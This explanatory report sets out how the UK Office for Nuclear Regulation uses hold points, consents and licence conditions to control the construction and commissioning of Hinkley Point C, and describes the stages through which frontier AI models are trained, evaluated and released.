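# Regulator hold points and consents in UK nuclear construction and commissioning, and what they would look like for AI

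## What is a hold point, and what stages does a reactor or an AI model pass through?

In the United Kingdom, a company building a nuclear power station needs written consent from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) before it can pass certain stages of the work. NNB GenCo, for example, is building two reactors at Hinkley Point C in Somerset. The steel vessel for the first reactor's core, which weighs about 500 tonnes, arrived in February 2023, according to EDF, the French energy group behind the project. NNB GenCo could not move it out of its store until ONR consented in late 2024, as ONR announced in *Major permissioning milestone reached at Hinkley Point C* (2024).

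The vessel's departure from the store was a hold point, which is a defined point in a nuclear project that the company may not pass until the responsible body releases it. *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025), which gives ONR's reasons for its decision, explains that NNB GenCo divided construction and commissioning (the testing of installed plant before normal operation) into stages with hold points between them. The vessel's was number 2.2.11. The company releases its hold points through an internal procedure, but in July 2023 ONR added a legal requirement to this one, so NNB GenCo also needed the regulator's consent. ONR does this only for stages it selects, and it can choose a lighter form of control. It allowed the second reactor's vessel to be installed by a quicker and less formal route, as it reported in *Regulator streamline approvals process for Hinkley Point C Unit 2 reactor installation*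 (2026).

### ONR and the goal-setting licence

Parliament created ONR through the Energy Act 2013, and in 2014 ONR took over from predecessor bodies that had licensed nuclear sites since 1960. According to *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026), from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), ONR regulates nuclear safety, ordinary health and safety on nuclear sites, civil nuclear security, the transport of radioactive material, and safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Other regulators are responsible for environmental protection, including the Environment Agency in England.

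ONR controls a project through the nuclear site licence. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may use a site to install or operate a reactor without one. ONR grants the licence to a single named company, the licensee, for a defined site. The licensee cannot transfer it, and it has no expiry date, so one licence can in principle run from construction through decades of operation to the clearance of the site. ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to it, which lawyers and inspectors cite by number, such as LC 14 on safety documentation.

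Most of these conditions state an aim and leave the method to the licensee, which is why people call the regime goal-setting. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) repeatedly requires the licensee to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for some matter. The condition on training, for example, requires suitable training for everyone on site whose work may affect safety, but sets no syllabus or minimum hours. The licensee writes the training scheme, and ONR judges whether it is adequate and whether the licensee follows it. A few conditions are more prescriptive. The nuclear safety committee, a panel that advises the licensee, must have at least seven members, with five present at any meeting, including one who is independent of the licensee's operations.

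This division of labour has a legal purpose and a practical one. DESNZ's report puts primary responsibility for safety on the licensee, and ONR's approval of a document or a stage does not remove that responsibility. Two sites may also hold very different plant, and a company that designs its own procedures can fit them to what it has. The drawback is that much depends on how inspectors interpret "adequate". ONR publishes Safety Assessment Principles and more detailed technical guides so that inspectors give the word roughly the same meaning from one site to the next, but they still have to use their judgement.

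The licensee uses its safety case to argue that it has met the goals. The safety case is the set of documents in which it sets out, with evidence, why an activity is safe enough to go ahead. LC 14 requires such documentation for every phase from design to decommissioning. An activity is safe enough when the licensee has reduced its risks until they are as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2021), a guide for applicants, licensees usually show this by following established good practice, without an explicit comparison of costs and benefits. Where good practice is unclear or does not fully apply, the licensee must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one, in money, time or trouble, would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Because the disproportion must be gross, the licensee still has to take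 a measure that costs somewhat more than its benefit seems to be worth.

The government is now reforming this system. In November 2025 a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce reported that the sector handled risk too cautiously and that safety cases had grown too long and technical. In March 2026 ministers committed to all 47 of its recommendations. One would create a Commission for Nuclear Regulation to take the main regulatory decisions. In *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), the barristers' chambers 39 Essex considered it unclear how much of ONR's role the Commission would absorb, and did not think any change ONR had made by August 2026 amounted to a radical reset of licensing. In September ONR and the Environment Agency told ministers what else they had done or planned to do to speed up licensing (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement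 reforms*, 2026).

### From a design to a reactor at full power

A project for a new type of reactor usually begins with generic design assessment, in which ONR and the Environment Agency examine the design independently of any particular site or operator. The process is voluntary, and ONR offers it before or alongside a licence application. Reactor vendors go through it to learn of objections while the plant is still only a design. If the regulators are satisfied, they issue an acceptance that is valid for ten years unless significant new information undermines it. The acceptance does not commit ONR to grant a licence or allow construction to begin.

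The next stage is the site licence. To get it, the applicant must show that the site is suitable and that its organisation can manage nuclear safety and comply with the licence conditions. The applicant does not yet need a finished safety case for the building work. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), the current edition of the guide, says that the pre-construction safety report can follow the licence, but the licensee must have it before safety-related construction starts.

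Construction legally starts with the first structural concrete for a building that matters to nuclear safety, typically the foundations under the reactor. Clearing the ground and putting up offices do not count, and a developer may do both without a licence. At Hinkley Point C, ONR required two separate consents. NNB GenCo needed the first before pouring any nuclear safety concrete on the site, as covered in ONR's *Commencement of First Nuclear Safety Concrete at Hinkley Point C*. It needed the second before pouring the common raft that carries the first reactor building and its neighbours, according to a later ONR report.

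Installation follows and overlaps with the building work. Contractors install the reactor vessel, steam generators, pumps, pipework, cabling and control systems, many of which manufacturers began making years earlier. During this stage the licensee also has to recruit and train the people who will run the plant, and ONR expects it to show at each major transition that its organisation has kept pace with construction.

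Once the parts are installed, the plant goes through commissioning, which the licence conditions define as the process by which systems are "made operational and verified to be in accordance with design assumptions". It starts without nuclear fuel. In cold testing, engineers fill the reactor's cooling circuit with water and raise the pressure above the highest expected in service to check for leaks and weak welds. In hot testing, they use heat from the coolant pumps to bring the circuit up to its working temperature and pressure, and check that valves, instruments and safety systems behave as the designers calculated.

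Under ONR's 2021 guide, a power station needs one consent to bring fuel onto the site and a further consent linked to first criticality, when the nuclear chain reaction first sustains itself. Between the two, operators load the fuel into the vessel and close it. Before testing with radioactive material begins, the licensee must have emergency arrangements in place and must have rehearsed them as appropriate. The reactor produces almost no power at first criticality. Operators then raise its output to full power in steps, holding at each level to run tests and compare the results with predictions. The licensee reports the commissioning results, including any anomalies, in a pre-operational safety report, which ONR must find satisfactory before normal operation.

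### Why one licence cannot settle safety for the whole project

The simplest reason for deciding in stages is timing. ONR first licensed Hinkley Point C in November 2012 but did not formally require NNB GenCo to seek consent for the first safety-related concrete until October 2016. If ONR had decided everything in 2012, it would have been judging a site, an organisation and its plans.

Much of the evidence that bears on safety becomes available only as the work proceeds. A design assessment can establish that a vessel made to the drawings would be strong enough, but checking that the delivered steel matches the drawings takes manufacturing records, inspections and tests on the metal itself. ONR's report on the first vessel listed 64 findings from the generic design assessment that NNB GenCo had been due to resolve by the time of installation. ONR agreed to defer 15 of them because they depended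 on work that would happen later. Six of the licensee's own open points on the vessel also remained unresolved, most of them to be settled before hot testing. No assessment at the licensing stage, however careful, could have closed these items.

The hazard also changes from stage to stage. A building site with no fuel can kill workers, but it cannot cause a radiation accident. Fresh uranium fuel is only mildly radioactive. Once the chain reaction has run for some time, the fuel is intensely radioactive and keeps giving off heat after shutdown, so the plant needs working cooling from then on. ONR says it sets hold points during construction because poor construction can have serious nuclear safety consequences once the plant operates.

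ONR issues the licence before the evidence is complete because, according to its 2026 guide, an early licence brings the development of the site and of the safety case under the licence conditions sooner. Otherwise the company would form its organisation and settle its plans outside the regime. A regulatory hold point stops work until the licensee has made its case and ONR has accepted it. ONR's inspectors also visit throughout construction, and it can direct a licensee to shut down an operation, but under inspection alone work would continue unless an inspector found grounds to intervene.

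### How a frontier AI model is made

A frontier AI model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest of its time. It is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the software turns an input, such as a question or a screenshot, into an output. Developers make a model by finding good values for the weights. Letting people use it is a separate step, which developers do in several ways.

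The first large stage is pre-training. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, code and often images, trains the model to predict the next fragment of text, and adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the errors. A frontier run uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Engineers usually carry out smaller trial runs first, which let them forecast the average prediction error of the big run fairly well. They are much less able to forecast which skills the finished model will have. During the run they save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, and they can test any checkpoint before the run ends.

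After pre-training, a model can continue text plausibly but is an erratic assistant. Developers therefore train it further, typically first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human preferences, often through a second model trained to imitate them, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Developers use this method heavily to improve long chains of reasoning and to train agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent already runs code and operates software during training, normally inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting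 anything outside.

Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Some tests measure ordinary competence in mathematics or programming. Others check for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving the user. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model misbehave. A low score is hard to interpret because better prompting, better tools or a little more training may draw out an ability the testers missed. Developers often publish a summary of the results in a document called a system card, usually at release.

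Internal deployment is the developer's use of a model inside its own company, before or without public release. Staff may use the model to write software, analyse experiments or help build its successor, sometimes giving it wide access to company systems. Internal deployment can start well before any customer sees the model.

Limited release opens the model to a chosen group, such as selected businesses, outside testers or security researchers. General release opens it to anyone who signs up and accepts the terms, through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. In both cases the weights normally stay on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, so the developer can monitor use, add filters, cut off a customer or withdraw the model.

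Releasing a model's weights means publishing the file of numbers itself. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately and train it further, including to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Some companies publish the weights on the day they announce a model, and others never publish them.

These stages overlap and repeat. Developers test checkpoints while training continues, and employees may use a version while colleagues are still evaluating it. After general release, the company often continues reinforcement learning and releases the result as an update. One pre-trained model can also be the starting point for several products, each with its own further training, so a product name does not always identify a single set of weights.

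## Which legal powers let the UK regulator stop nuclear work?

ONR can stop work on a nuclear site because Parliament has made it an offence to breach the conditions of a site licence, and several of those conditions let ONR forbid the next step. Licensees also give ONR powers in their own procedures. ONR often uses these powers instead, although they have no direct statutory force.

### The Act and the licence conditions

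Section 1 of the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 bans installing or operating a reactor without a site licence. Ministers can extend the ban by regulation to other installations, such as plants that store or process nuclear fuel. The ban does not cover reactors that form part of a ship or other means of transport, and since September 2024 it has not covered fusion plants. Installing a reactor without a licence is an offence, so a company cannot avoid ONR's conditions by not applying for a licence.

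Section 4 requires ONR, when it grants a licence, to attach whatever conditions it considers "necessary or desirable in the interests of safety". As 39 Essex Chambers point out, the Act leaves this judgement to ONR's discretion. ONR may also add, vary or revoke conditions at any later time. Conditions can cover design, siting, construction, operation, modification and maintenance, and can deal with accidents as well as normal running. Most of the limits on this power are procedural. ONR must act in writing, consider representations from organisations that represent people with duties on the site, and consult the environmental regulator if a condition affects radioactive waste.

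Parliament therefore listed no hold points. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulated nuclear sites before ONR, developed a standard set of conditions for every licence, according to its *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions*. ONR still lists its 2017 handbook of the conditions on its *Latest publications* page.

These conditions concern nuclear safety. ONR has separate powers of permission in other fields, which it summarises in *Regulatory Permissioning* (2023). Under security regulations of 2003, for example, a site must follow a security plan that ONR has approved and get ONR's approval before changing it.

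### The conditions that control change

Five conditions govern the building, alteration and dismantling of plant. LC 19 covers the construction or installation of new plant, LC 20 covers design changes during construction, and LC 21 covers commissioning. LC 22 covers modifications and experiments on existing plant, and LC 35 covers decommissioning. All five concern plant, processes or changes that "may affect safety". In its inspection guide *LC19* (2021), ONR applies that phrase even to equipment that has no direct safety role but could affect safety if it failed.

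Each of the five conditions requires the licensee to make and implement adequate arrangements for controlling the work. ONR may call for and approve any part of these arrangements, and the licensee then cannot change that part without ONR's approval. The arrangements must divide the work into stages where appropriate, and ONR may forbid the licensee to start, or to move from one stage to the next, without its consent.

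LC 20 and LC 22 also require licensees to classify each change by its safety significance. The licensee's internal review, and often ONR's involvement, depends on this classification. In its guide *LC20* (2021), ONR expects licensees to assume that the change has been badly designed or carried out, and to classify it by the harm that could follow, however unlikely that harm is. Schemes that take likelihood into account often produce lower categories. ONR also expects licensees to consider related changes together, so that nobody can split one significant modification into several minor ones.

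Under LC 20, ONR lets a licensee adopt a design change during construction before it has the full justification, because there is no nuclear risk until commissioning with radioactive material. The licensee must record what it still has to prove, track those items, and resolve them before it introduces any radiological hazard.

LC 22 applies for as long as the plant exists and covers a wide range of modifications and experiments. The licence defines a modification as any alteration to buildings, plants, operations, processes or safety cases, including repairs and replacements. A change to the safety case is therefore a modification even if the hardware stays the same. An experiment is any test or non-routine activity outside commissioning and the regular testing programme.

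LC 35 also lets ONR direct a licensee to start decommissioning if ONR considers it to be in the interests of safety.

### LC 19(4), clause by clause

LC 19(4) is the source of the legally binding hold points in construction. It has three sentences.

Under LC 19, the licensee's arrangements "shall where appropriate divide the construction or installation into stages". The licensee draws up these stages, and the condition contains no standard list of them for a reactor. ONR can influence them because LC 19(2) lets it require its approval for the part of the arrangements that contains them.

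The next sentence creates the hold point. It bars the licensee from starting the work, or from passing between stages, until ONR consents, but only if ONR has issued a specification to that effect. Each part of the wording has a practical effect:

- "Where ONR so specifies" means that the default is no hold point. Unless ONR issues a specification, LC 19(4) does not require its consent, and the licensee moves between stages under its own procedures. ONR may specify all the stages or only some of them.
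- "Not commence nor thereafter proceed" means that a specification can cover the start of the work as well as any later transition.
- "Without the consent of ONR" means that ONR has to act before work can go on. LC 1 treats every reference to a consent or specification as a reference to a written document, so an inspector's favourable remark in a meeting does not release the hold point. The condition also sets no deadline after which consent is automatic.

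The specification that ONR issued in July 2023 for the first Hinkley Point C reactor vessel worked in this way.

Under the last sentence, the arrangements must require adequate documentation to justify the safety of the proposed work and must, where appropriate, provide for the licensee to send it to ONR. The licensee needs this justification whether or not ONR has set a hold point.

This evidence normally comes from the safety case under LC 14. According to ONR's guide, LC 19 is meant to keep the plant true to its justified design while contractors build it, and does not directly test whether the safety case is adequate. But when ONR sets a hold point, it may assess the safety case before deciding on consent. ONR expects the case to be mature enough to show that each stage is safe before it starts. On a complex project, the licensee may need to divide the case further, for example between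 the building structure and the equipment inside it.

ONR also expects the construction programme to include time for ONR's assessment, on top of the time the licensee needs for its internal review. Scheduling the next stage for the day after internal approval would not follow this guidance.

### Halting work already under way

A specification applies only to the start of the work or the move from one stage to the next. LC 19(5) lets ONR intervene at any other time. If ONR directs the licensee to halt construction or installation, the licensee must do so and cannot restart without ONR's consent.

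Under LC 19(5), ONR can direct the licensee to halt work at any stage of the project, with or without an earlier specification. LC 19(5) itself states no test that ONR must meet first. In effect, ONR can create a hold point in the middle of a stage. The licensee can plan around a specified hold point months ahead, whereas a direction to halt can interrupt contractors who are already at work.

LC 22(5) gives ONR the same power to halt modifications and experiments on existing plant. LC 35(7) covers decommissioning, and LC 36(6) covers changes to the company's structure or resources.

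LC 20 (design changes during construction) and LC 21 (commissioning) give ONR no power to halt work, but this gap is probably small in practice. A direction under LC 19(5) would stop the construction that a design change is part of. LC 31 lets ONR direct the licensee to shut down "any plant, operation or process on the site" within a period ONR sets, and the licensee then needs consent to restart. Since the licence defines operations to include testing, LC 31 seems broad enough to cover commissioning tests.

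### The six primary powers

ONR calls the powers written into the licence conditions primary powers. Its guide for inspectors, *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), lists six: specification, consent, direction, notification, approval and agreement.

A specification identifies what a requirement will apply to. Under LC 19(4), it identifies the stage that needs consent. ONR can also specify smaller matters, such as kinds of incident that the licensee must have arrangements to report (LC 7) or, after consulting the licensee, extra tests on a plant (LC 29).

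A consent permits the licensee to do something it may not otherwise do. Besides the stage-by-stage consents, a licensee needs ONR's consent to send most nuclear matter to a place in the UK that is not a relevant site (LC 5). That requirement applies automatically, but other consent requirements apply only if ONR has specified them, including those for the first delivery of nuclear matter intended for a new installation (LC 4) and for restarting a plant after a periodic shutdown (LC 30).

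A direction orders the licensee to act or to stop. ONR can direct a shutdown under LC 31 or a halt under LC 19(5). It can also direct the licensee to review and reassess safety (LC 15) or to dispose of accumulated radioactive waste (LC 33).

ONR uses a notification to tell the licensee of a decision that triggers a duty. For example, licensees appoint duly authorised persons to control safety-related operations. If ONR considers one of them unfit for the role, it can notify the licensee under LC 12(5), and the licensee must ensure that the person stops acting in that role. ONR can similarly remove a member of the nuclear safety committee under LC 13(5). Under LC 21(8), if ONR notifies the licensee, the licensee must submit its safety case and obtain consent before operating newly commissioned plant.

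An approval fixes the content of a document or arrangement. The licensee cannot form a nuclear safety committee until ONR has approved its terms of reference (LC 13(2)). ONR may also require the licensee to get approval for operating rules, the limits within which the plant must run (LC 23(4)), and for parts of the plant maintenance schedule (LC 28(4)). The licensee needs a further approval to change the approved text.

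ONR uses only some of these powers for primary hold points. It creates each one by specification, by direction or, under LC 21(8), by notification, and releases it only by consent.

The sixth power, agreement, lets ONR relax a requirement on the licensee. ONR can agree to suspend an approved operating rule temporarily (LC 23(6)), lengthen an interval in the maintenance schedule (LC 28(7)), or extend the time a plant may run before its next periodic shutdown (LC 30(2)).

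### Agreement at Hinkley Point B

ONR used LC 30(2) in 2021 at Hinkley Point B, an older power station near the one now under construction. LC 30(1) requires a licensee to shut plant down for inspection and maintenance when its maintenance schedule requires it. The relevant part of Hinkley Point B's schedule, which ONR had approved under LC 28(4), set a shutdown within three years of ONR's last consent to start up. ONR gave that consent for Reactor 4 on 25 May 2018, so the reactor had to shut down by 24 May 2021.

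EDF Energy Nuclear Generation, the licensee, asked to extend the operating period by a year. The station was near the end of its generating life, and the extension would allow two more runs of about six months each. ONR recorded in *Extension to Hinkley Point B Reactor 4 Operating Period* (2021) that the reactor would still stop roughly every six months, because a separate safety case required inspections of its graphite core. With those stops, it would accumulate at most 1,011 days at power by May 2022, fewer than the 1,095 days in a normal three-year period.

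The licensee argued that the plant's operating history and its 2018 inspections were satisfactory, that nothing in the existing safety case prevented the delay, and that the risk would stay as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). ONR's civil, mechanical, electrical and control engineering specialists examined samples of the supporting documents. Its graphite and structural integrity specialists reviewed the proposal and decided that it did not need a full assessment in their fields.

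The licensee considered that the change did not affect nuclear safety. ONR tested this by lengthening the interval between major shutdowns from three years to four in the reactor's risk model. The calculated frequency of accident category DB5 rose by about 1.5%, from 7.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.49 × 10⁻⁶, because some components would go longer without a test. ONR judged the increase small, and none of the components involved had high risk significance.

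The specialists found points to follow up. The mechanical inspector questioned how a panel at the station had reached one of its decisions about the shutdown, and wanted confirmation that staff would still inspect certain bolts on the machines that circulate the reactor's cooling gas if they opened the casing. ONR passed these points to its site inspector and the station's action-tracking system, then agreed to the extension through licence instrument 565.

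Without the agreement, the licensee would have been legally required to shut the reactor down in May 2021, whereas a licensee that lacks a consent under LC 19(4) must not start work.

### Derived powers

ONR finds that its primary powers are often unnecessary for controlling an activity, and that the rules on when it can use them and how it imposes and releases them can be inflexible. It therefore also uses derived powers, which licensees create in the arrangements they write under LCs 19 to 22, 35 and 36.

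For example, a licensee's procedure for modifications might bar it from starting any change in its highest safety category until ONR has agreed. The licensee has bound itself to this rule, which LC 22 does not itself contain. ONR exercises this control by assessing the proposal and issuing its agreement.

ONR's guide describes four kinds of derived power that ONR exercises through a licence instrument, the formal numbered document it also uses to grant consents. The most common is an agreement, which allows an activity to start. An acknowledgement confirms that ONR has received a proposal, which implies that the licensee may proceed. A notification tells the licensee either that ONR will take no formal action or that it intends to assess the safety case, in which case the activity should wait. A specification makes an activity subject to ONR's agreement or adds hold points within a proposal.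 ONR can use it when the licensee's own classification would have let the work go ahead without permission but ONR considers the matter too significant for that.

"Agreement" and "specification" can each mean either a primary power or a derived power, and the two have different effects. A primary agreement, as at Hinkley Point B, is a concession from a licence requirement. A derived agreement is permission to begin something under the licensee's own procedure. "Consent" does not have this ambiguity, because derived powers do not include approval, consent or direction.

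ONR values this system because ONR can match its control to the hazard, and because the licensee can revise the powers, after consulting ONR, as circumstances change. ONR also believes the system encourages companies to regulate themselves effectively. The approach is well established. In 2017 the Regulatory Policy Committee validated ONR's estimate of the effect on business of its *Revised Guidance on Flexible Permissioning* (2017).

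The main weakness of a derived power is that it exists only because the licensee has agreed to provide it. ONR's guidance is not entirely consistent on whether a licensee must do so. The LC 20 guide says a licensee's arrangements can be adequate without derived powers, while the LC 19 guide, issued in the same month, says arrangements should give ONR the powers it needs to be flexible. Neither guide is mandatory. But a licensee that refused would gain little, because ONR could then specify the stages it cared about and require formal consents.

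### Enhanced implementation, management and control

ONR uses a still lighter form of control, enhanced implementation, management and control (EIM&C), when a proposal is less important to safety and a licence instrument would be disproportionate. It can also use EIM&C after issuing a licence instrument, to check that the licensee is properly controlling the permitted work.

EIM&C still involves hold points. The licensee's arrangements should describe how ONR sets and releases them, and the method must be one that ONR considers adequate. ONR can release a hold point by email, by ordinary letter, in the minutes of a properly constituted meeting with the licensee, or through a finding in an ONR report. An inspector gives the reasons for the release in a short decision record, whereas a licence instrument needs a project assessment report and a check by an independent inspector before ONR issues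 it.

For some activities, ONR can rely on an inspection alone, without a separate specialist assessment of the documents. It considers this suitable when, for example, the licensee is repeating a kind of work that ONR has permitted before and the inspector needs to examine only the differences. ONR may also choose to receive a safety submission for information only, in which case the licensee can proceed without a regulatory hold point.

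| Form of control | Who creates the power | What releases the hold point | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary power | ONR, in conditions attached to the licence under the 1965 Act | A consent, issued as a licence instrument | Binding in law; a breach is an offence |
| Derived power exercised by licence instrument | The licensee, in its own arrangements | Usually an agreement, issued as a licence instrument | No direct statutory force; ONR can turn to its primary powers |
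| EIM&C | The licensee, in arrangements that ONR considers adequate | An email, letter, meeting minute or ONR report | No direct statutory force; ONR can turn to its primary powers |

### What happens if a licensee carries on regardless

If a licensee passes a primary hold point without consent, it contravenes a licence condition and commits an offence under section 4 of the Act. So does any person with duties on the site who committed the contravention, so prosecutors can charge an individual manager or engineer as well as the company. In England, Wales and Scotland, the maximum sentence after trial on indictment, the procedure for serious offences, is two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both. In Northern Ireland, the maximum prison term is five years, and the fine is also unlimited. Lower courts can impose only shorter sentences. In Scotland, for example, the maximum is 12 months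 in prison and a £20,000 fine.

On the government's legislation website, section 4(10A), the penalty clause for England and Wales, applies to a person convicted under subsection (7). This looks like a drafting slip, because subsection (7) only defines radioactive waste and the offence is in subsection (10).

Ignoring a derived power is not in itself an offence. If a licensee does so, ONR considers whether to use its primary powers to secure compliance, for example by directing the licensee to halt construction under LC 19(5). It can also take other enforcement action in proportion to the safety significance of what happened. The licensee might still have broken its licence, because LC 19(1) requires it to implement its arrangements as well as make them. If those arrangements commit it to waiting for ONR's agreement and it goes ahead without it, it has arguably failed to implement them.

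ONR's most drastic sanction is to revoke the licence, which it may do at any time after consulting the environmental regulator. The company would still have obligations after revocation, and ONR could give it directions to prevent injury or damage from radiation on the site until the company's legal period of responsibility ends.

### Changing or withdrawing a decision

Under LC 1(3), ONR may modify, revise or withdraw a consent, approval or direction, in whole or in part. ONR's legal advice is that this also applies to the other three primary powers (specifications, notifications and agreements), although the clause does not mention them. ONR should process the change in much the same way as the original decision. If it replaces only part of an earlier licence instrument, the new one must make clear which part of the old one remains in force.

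ONR can withdraw a specification it no longer needs, which removes the hold point, or withdraw a consent if it changes its mind about the work. It can also vary the licence condition itself under section 4, although that would be a much larger step.

The licensee can change derived powers by revising its arrangements, normally after consulting ONR. But if ONR approves the relevant part of the arrangements under LC 19(2), the licensee cannot remove a derived power without ONR's approval.

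### Why consent leaves responsibility with the licensee

A consent under LC 19(4) lifts one prohibition. It is not a finding that the plant is safe, and all other conditions still apply. The licensee must train its staff, keep the work under qualified supervision, follow the justified design and control any changes to it. If it breaches one of those duties, it is liable under section 4, and ONR can halt the work.

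ONR's way of gathering evidence fits that division of responsibility. Its inspectors examine samples of the safety documentation, as they did at Hinkley Point B, so a consent cannot guarantee that every drawing, weld and calculation is right. Only the licensee is in a position to check them all. ONR requires the licensee to complete its own review, including any advice from its nuclear safety committee, before formal assessment starts.

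ONR warns its inspectors that excessive or premature engagement with a licensee can compromise their independence and lead the licensee to assume, wrongly, that ONR has accepted an immature proposal. In exceptional cases, when a deadline is tight, inspectors may read a mature draft early to familiarise themselves with it, but they should give no formal feedback until the licensee has finished its own process and formally submitted the document.

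## How does the regulator decide where to place a hold point?

The licensee draws up the stages of the work, so it usually identifies the hold points first. ONR then decides which hold points to control itself and which power to use.

### From the licensee's list to ONR's choice

NNB GenCo keeps a numbered list of hold points for Hinkley Point C. According to ONR, the company places them at milestones where there is "a step change in the risk" that badly planned or badly executed work will affect nuclear safety. Releasing a primary hold point requires the company's most extensive internal review and its board's approval, while a secondary one requires less. The company's labels do not determine which power ONR uses. ONR used a primary power for the first vessel's departure from its store, although that hold point's number, 2.2.11, is in the series NNB GenCo calls secondary.

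ONR encourages licensees to propose candidate hold points well in advance, in a strategy document or logic diagram that explains the basis for involving ONR and other regulators. ONR and the licensee review the document at regular meetings and revise it as the project changes. For each candidate, ONR's lead inspector finds out what the activity involves, what could go wrong, what evidence the licensee is preparing and when it will be ready. If the inspector concludes that ONR needs no hold point of its own, the licensee proceeds under its internal procedure. Otherwise, the licensee's arrangements may let the inspector choose between a licence instrument under a derived power and EIM&C. An inspector considering a primary power should consult the senior staff authorised to use it.

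Hold points also give the licensee deadlines for evidence. When ONR finishes a generic design assessment, it ties its unresolved findings to later milestones. In 2018, ONR recorded that it had tied 118 findings on the Hinkley Point C design to pouring the nuclear island concrete. It tied 64 to installing the unit 1 reactor vessel. If ONR controls the milestone, it can refuse to let the project move on until the licensee has dealt with the findings, or agree to a later date.

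### What ONR weighs

ONR asks inspectors to consider eight matters when they choose a form of control:

- the hazard and risk of the activity
- its complexity
- its novelty
- the margins of safety
- the capability of the equipment
- the effect on the plant's most important structures and systems
- how far the safety case relies on people acting correctly
- the previous regulatory history

The list comes without scores or weights, so two inspectors could reasonably differ over a borderline case.

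At Hinkley Point C, ONR also applied a more general test. It looked for stages that could significantly increase the nuclear risk of the running plant if they were planned or carried out badly. In 2016 it judged that the first nuclear safety concrete and the nuclear island concrete met this test on unit 1, the first of the two reactors. The test concerns the finished plant, so the danger of the work itself matters little.

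ONR can tighten or loosen its control based on a company's record. In early 2018 ONR imposed a hold point on the first delivery of a major reactor component because NNB GenCo had found shortfalls in the performance of Framatome, the French company making much of the equipment. In 2026 ONR used a lighter form of control for the unit 2 vessel because it had gained confidence in NNB GenCo's arrangements during the work on unit 1.

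ONR has also acted on considerations outside the eight, including the length of time since its last formal judgement on the project. When ONR planned its work in 2013, it expected more than three years to pass between granting the licence and reporting on the first concrete. It therefore agreed with NNB GenCo to hold a review in 2014, which ONR called a convergence point. At the review, which did not stop any work, ONR recorded its collective view of the company's progress, and both organisations practised their procedures before a consent depended on them.

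### Why ONR holds work that releases no radiation

ONR controls the pouring of concrete on an empty site, even though it exposes nobody to radiation, because early work can make a later safety improvement impossible or too costly. This is known as foreclosure of options.

The first nuclear safety concrete at Hinkley Point C went into the technical galleries, a network of mostly underground concrete structures that carry cooling water, gases and electricity between buildings. ONR regarded the galleries as relatively simple to build, but their position constrains where other buildings can stand, and their size limits the pipes and cables that can run through them. ONR therefore checked that the cooling pipes had enough margin to carry more water if later design work required it, and that the galleries had room for maintenance. It also looked at a redesign of the ventilation in the buildings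 that house safety equipment. The redesign did not change the galleries, but if it had required changes to those buildings, it could have altered the site layout that building the galleries would fix.

Pouring the nuclear island concrete closes off more options. The concrete forms a cross-shaped slab of about 6,800 square metres, typically four metres thick under the reactor building. The slab also carries the fuel building and four buildings of electrical and safety equipment. ONR explained that the concrete structures fix the limits on structural strength, the response to an earthquake, the space for equipment and some of the access. NNB GenCo made the pour a primary hold point for those reasons, and ONR chose a primary power to control it.

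A late fix can fail the ALARP test even when everyone agrees that it would make the plant safer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a wider gallery would bring a safety benefit worth £500,000. While the gallery is still a drawing, widening it adds £750,000 to the cost. That is more than the benefit but not grossly disproportionate to it, so the licensee has to widen the gallery. Once contractors have buried the gallery under roads and buildings, the same change might cost £50 million. The benefit is the same, but the licensee can now argue that widening the gallery is no longer reasonably practicable. ONR's guide calls these "negative" or "reverse" risk arguments, and says that preventing them is one reason to control construction and early testing. If ONR decides before the concrete is poured, it can judge whether the licensee will have reduced the risks far enough by the time any radioactive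 material is on the plant.

The same reasoning applies to minor jobs. ONR usually does not intervene in a licensee's lowest category of work, but its guide makes an exception for cheap, low-risk enabling works that could foreseeably prevent the licensee from reducing risks to ALARP later.

Holding back the concrete pour does not remove the problem entirely, because the design is still changing when the contractors are ready to pour. In 2018 ONR accepted that fixing the design of the nuclear island slab would leave some risk of foreclosing options. Its specialists judged that risk acceptably small and adequately managed. NNB GenCo was using some inputs to the structural design that it would substantiate only after construction. It was also asking ONR to agree to several major design changes, including a switch to dry storage of spent fuel that affected the fuel building. ONR's assessors were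 content for the company to complete some of the justification after the pour, and ONR recorded the remaining risks as issues to follow up. ONR could have avoided those risks only by waiting for a finished design, which would have delayed construction for much longer.

### The hold points at Hinkley Point C

ONR's documents record at least eight occasions on which ONR controlled a stage of the project.

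| Stage and hold point number | Form of control | How ONR imposed and released it | Permission given |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear safety concrete (1.2.1) | Primary power | Specification LI 504 (October 2016); consent LI 509 | March 2017 |
| Unit 1 pumping station (2.2.1) | Derived power | Specification LI 508 (December 2016); agreement LI 511 | July 2018 |
| Unit 1 nuclear island concrete (1.2.2) | Primary power | Specification LI 505 (October 2016); consent LI 518 | November 2018 |
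| Unit 1 bulk mechanical and electrical installation (2.2.20) | Derived power | Specification and agreement under the licensee's LC 19(1) arrangements | November 2021 |
| First major reactor component delivered to site (2.2.10) | Derived power | Specification (early 2018); agreement LI 523 | June 2022 |
| Unit 1 reactor vessel leaves the factory | EIM&C | No licence instrument | November 2022 |
| Unit 1 reactor vessel installation (2.2.11) | Primary power | Specification LI 525 (July 2023); consent LI 529 | November 2024 |
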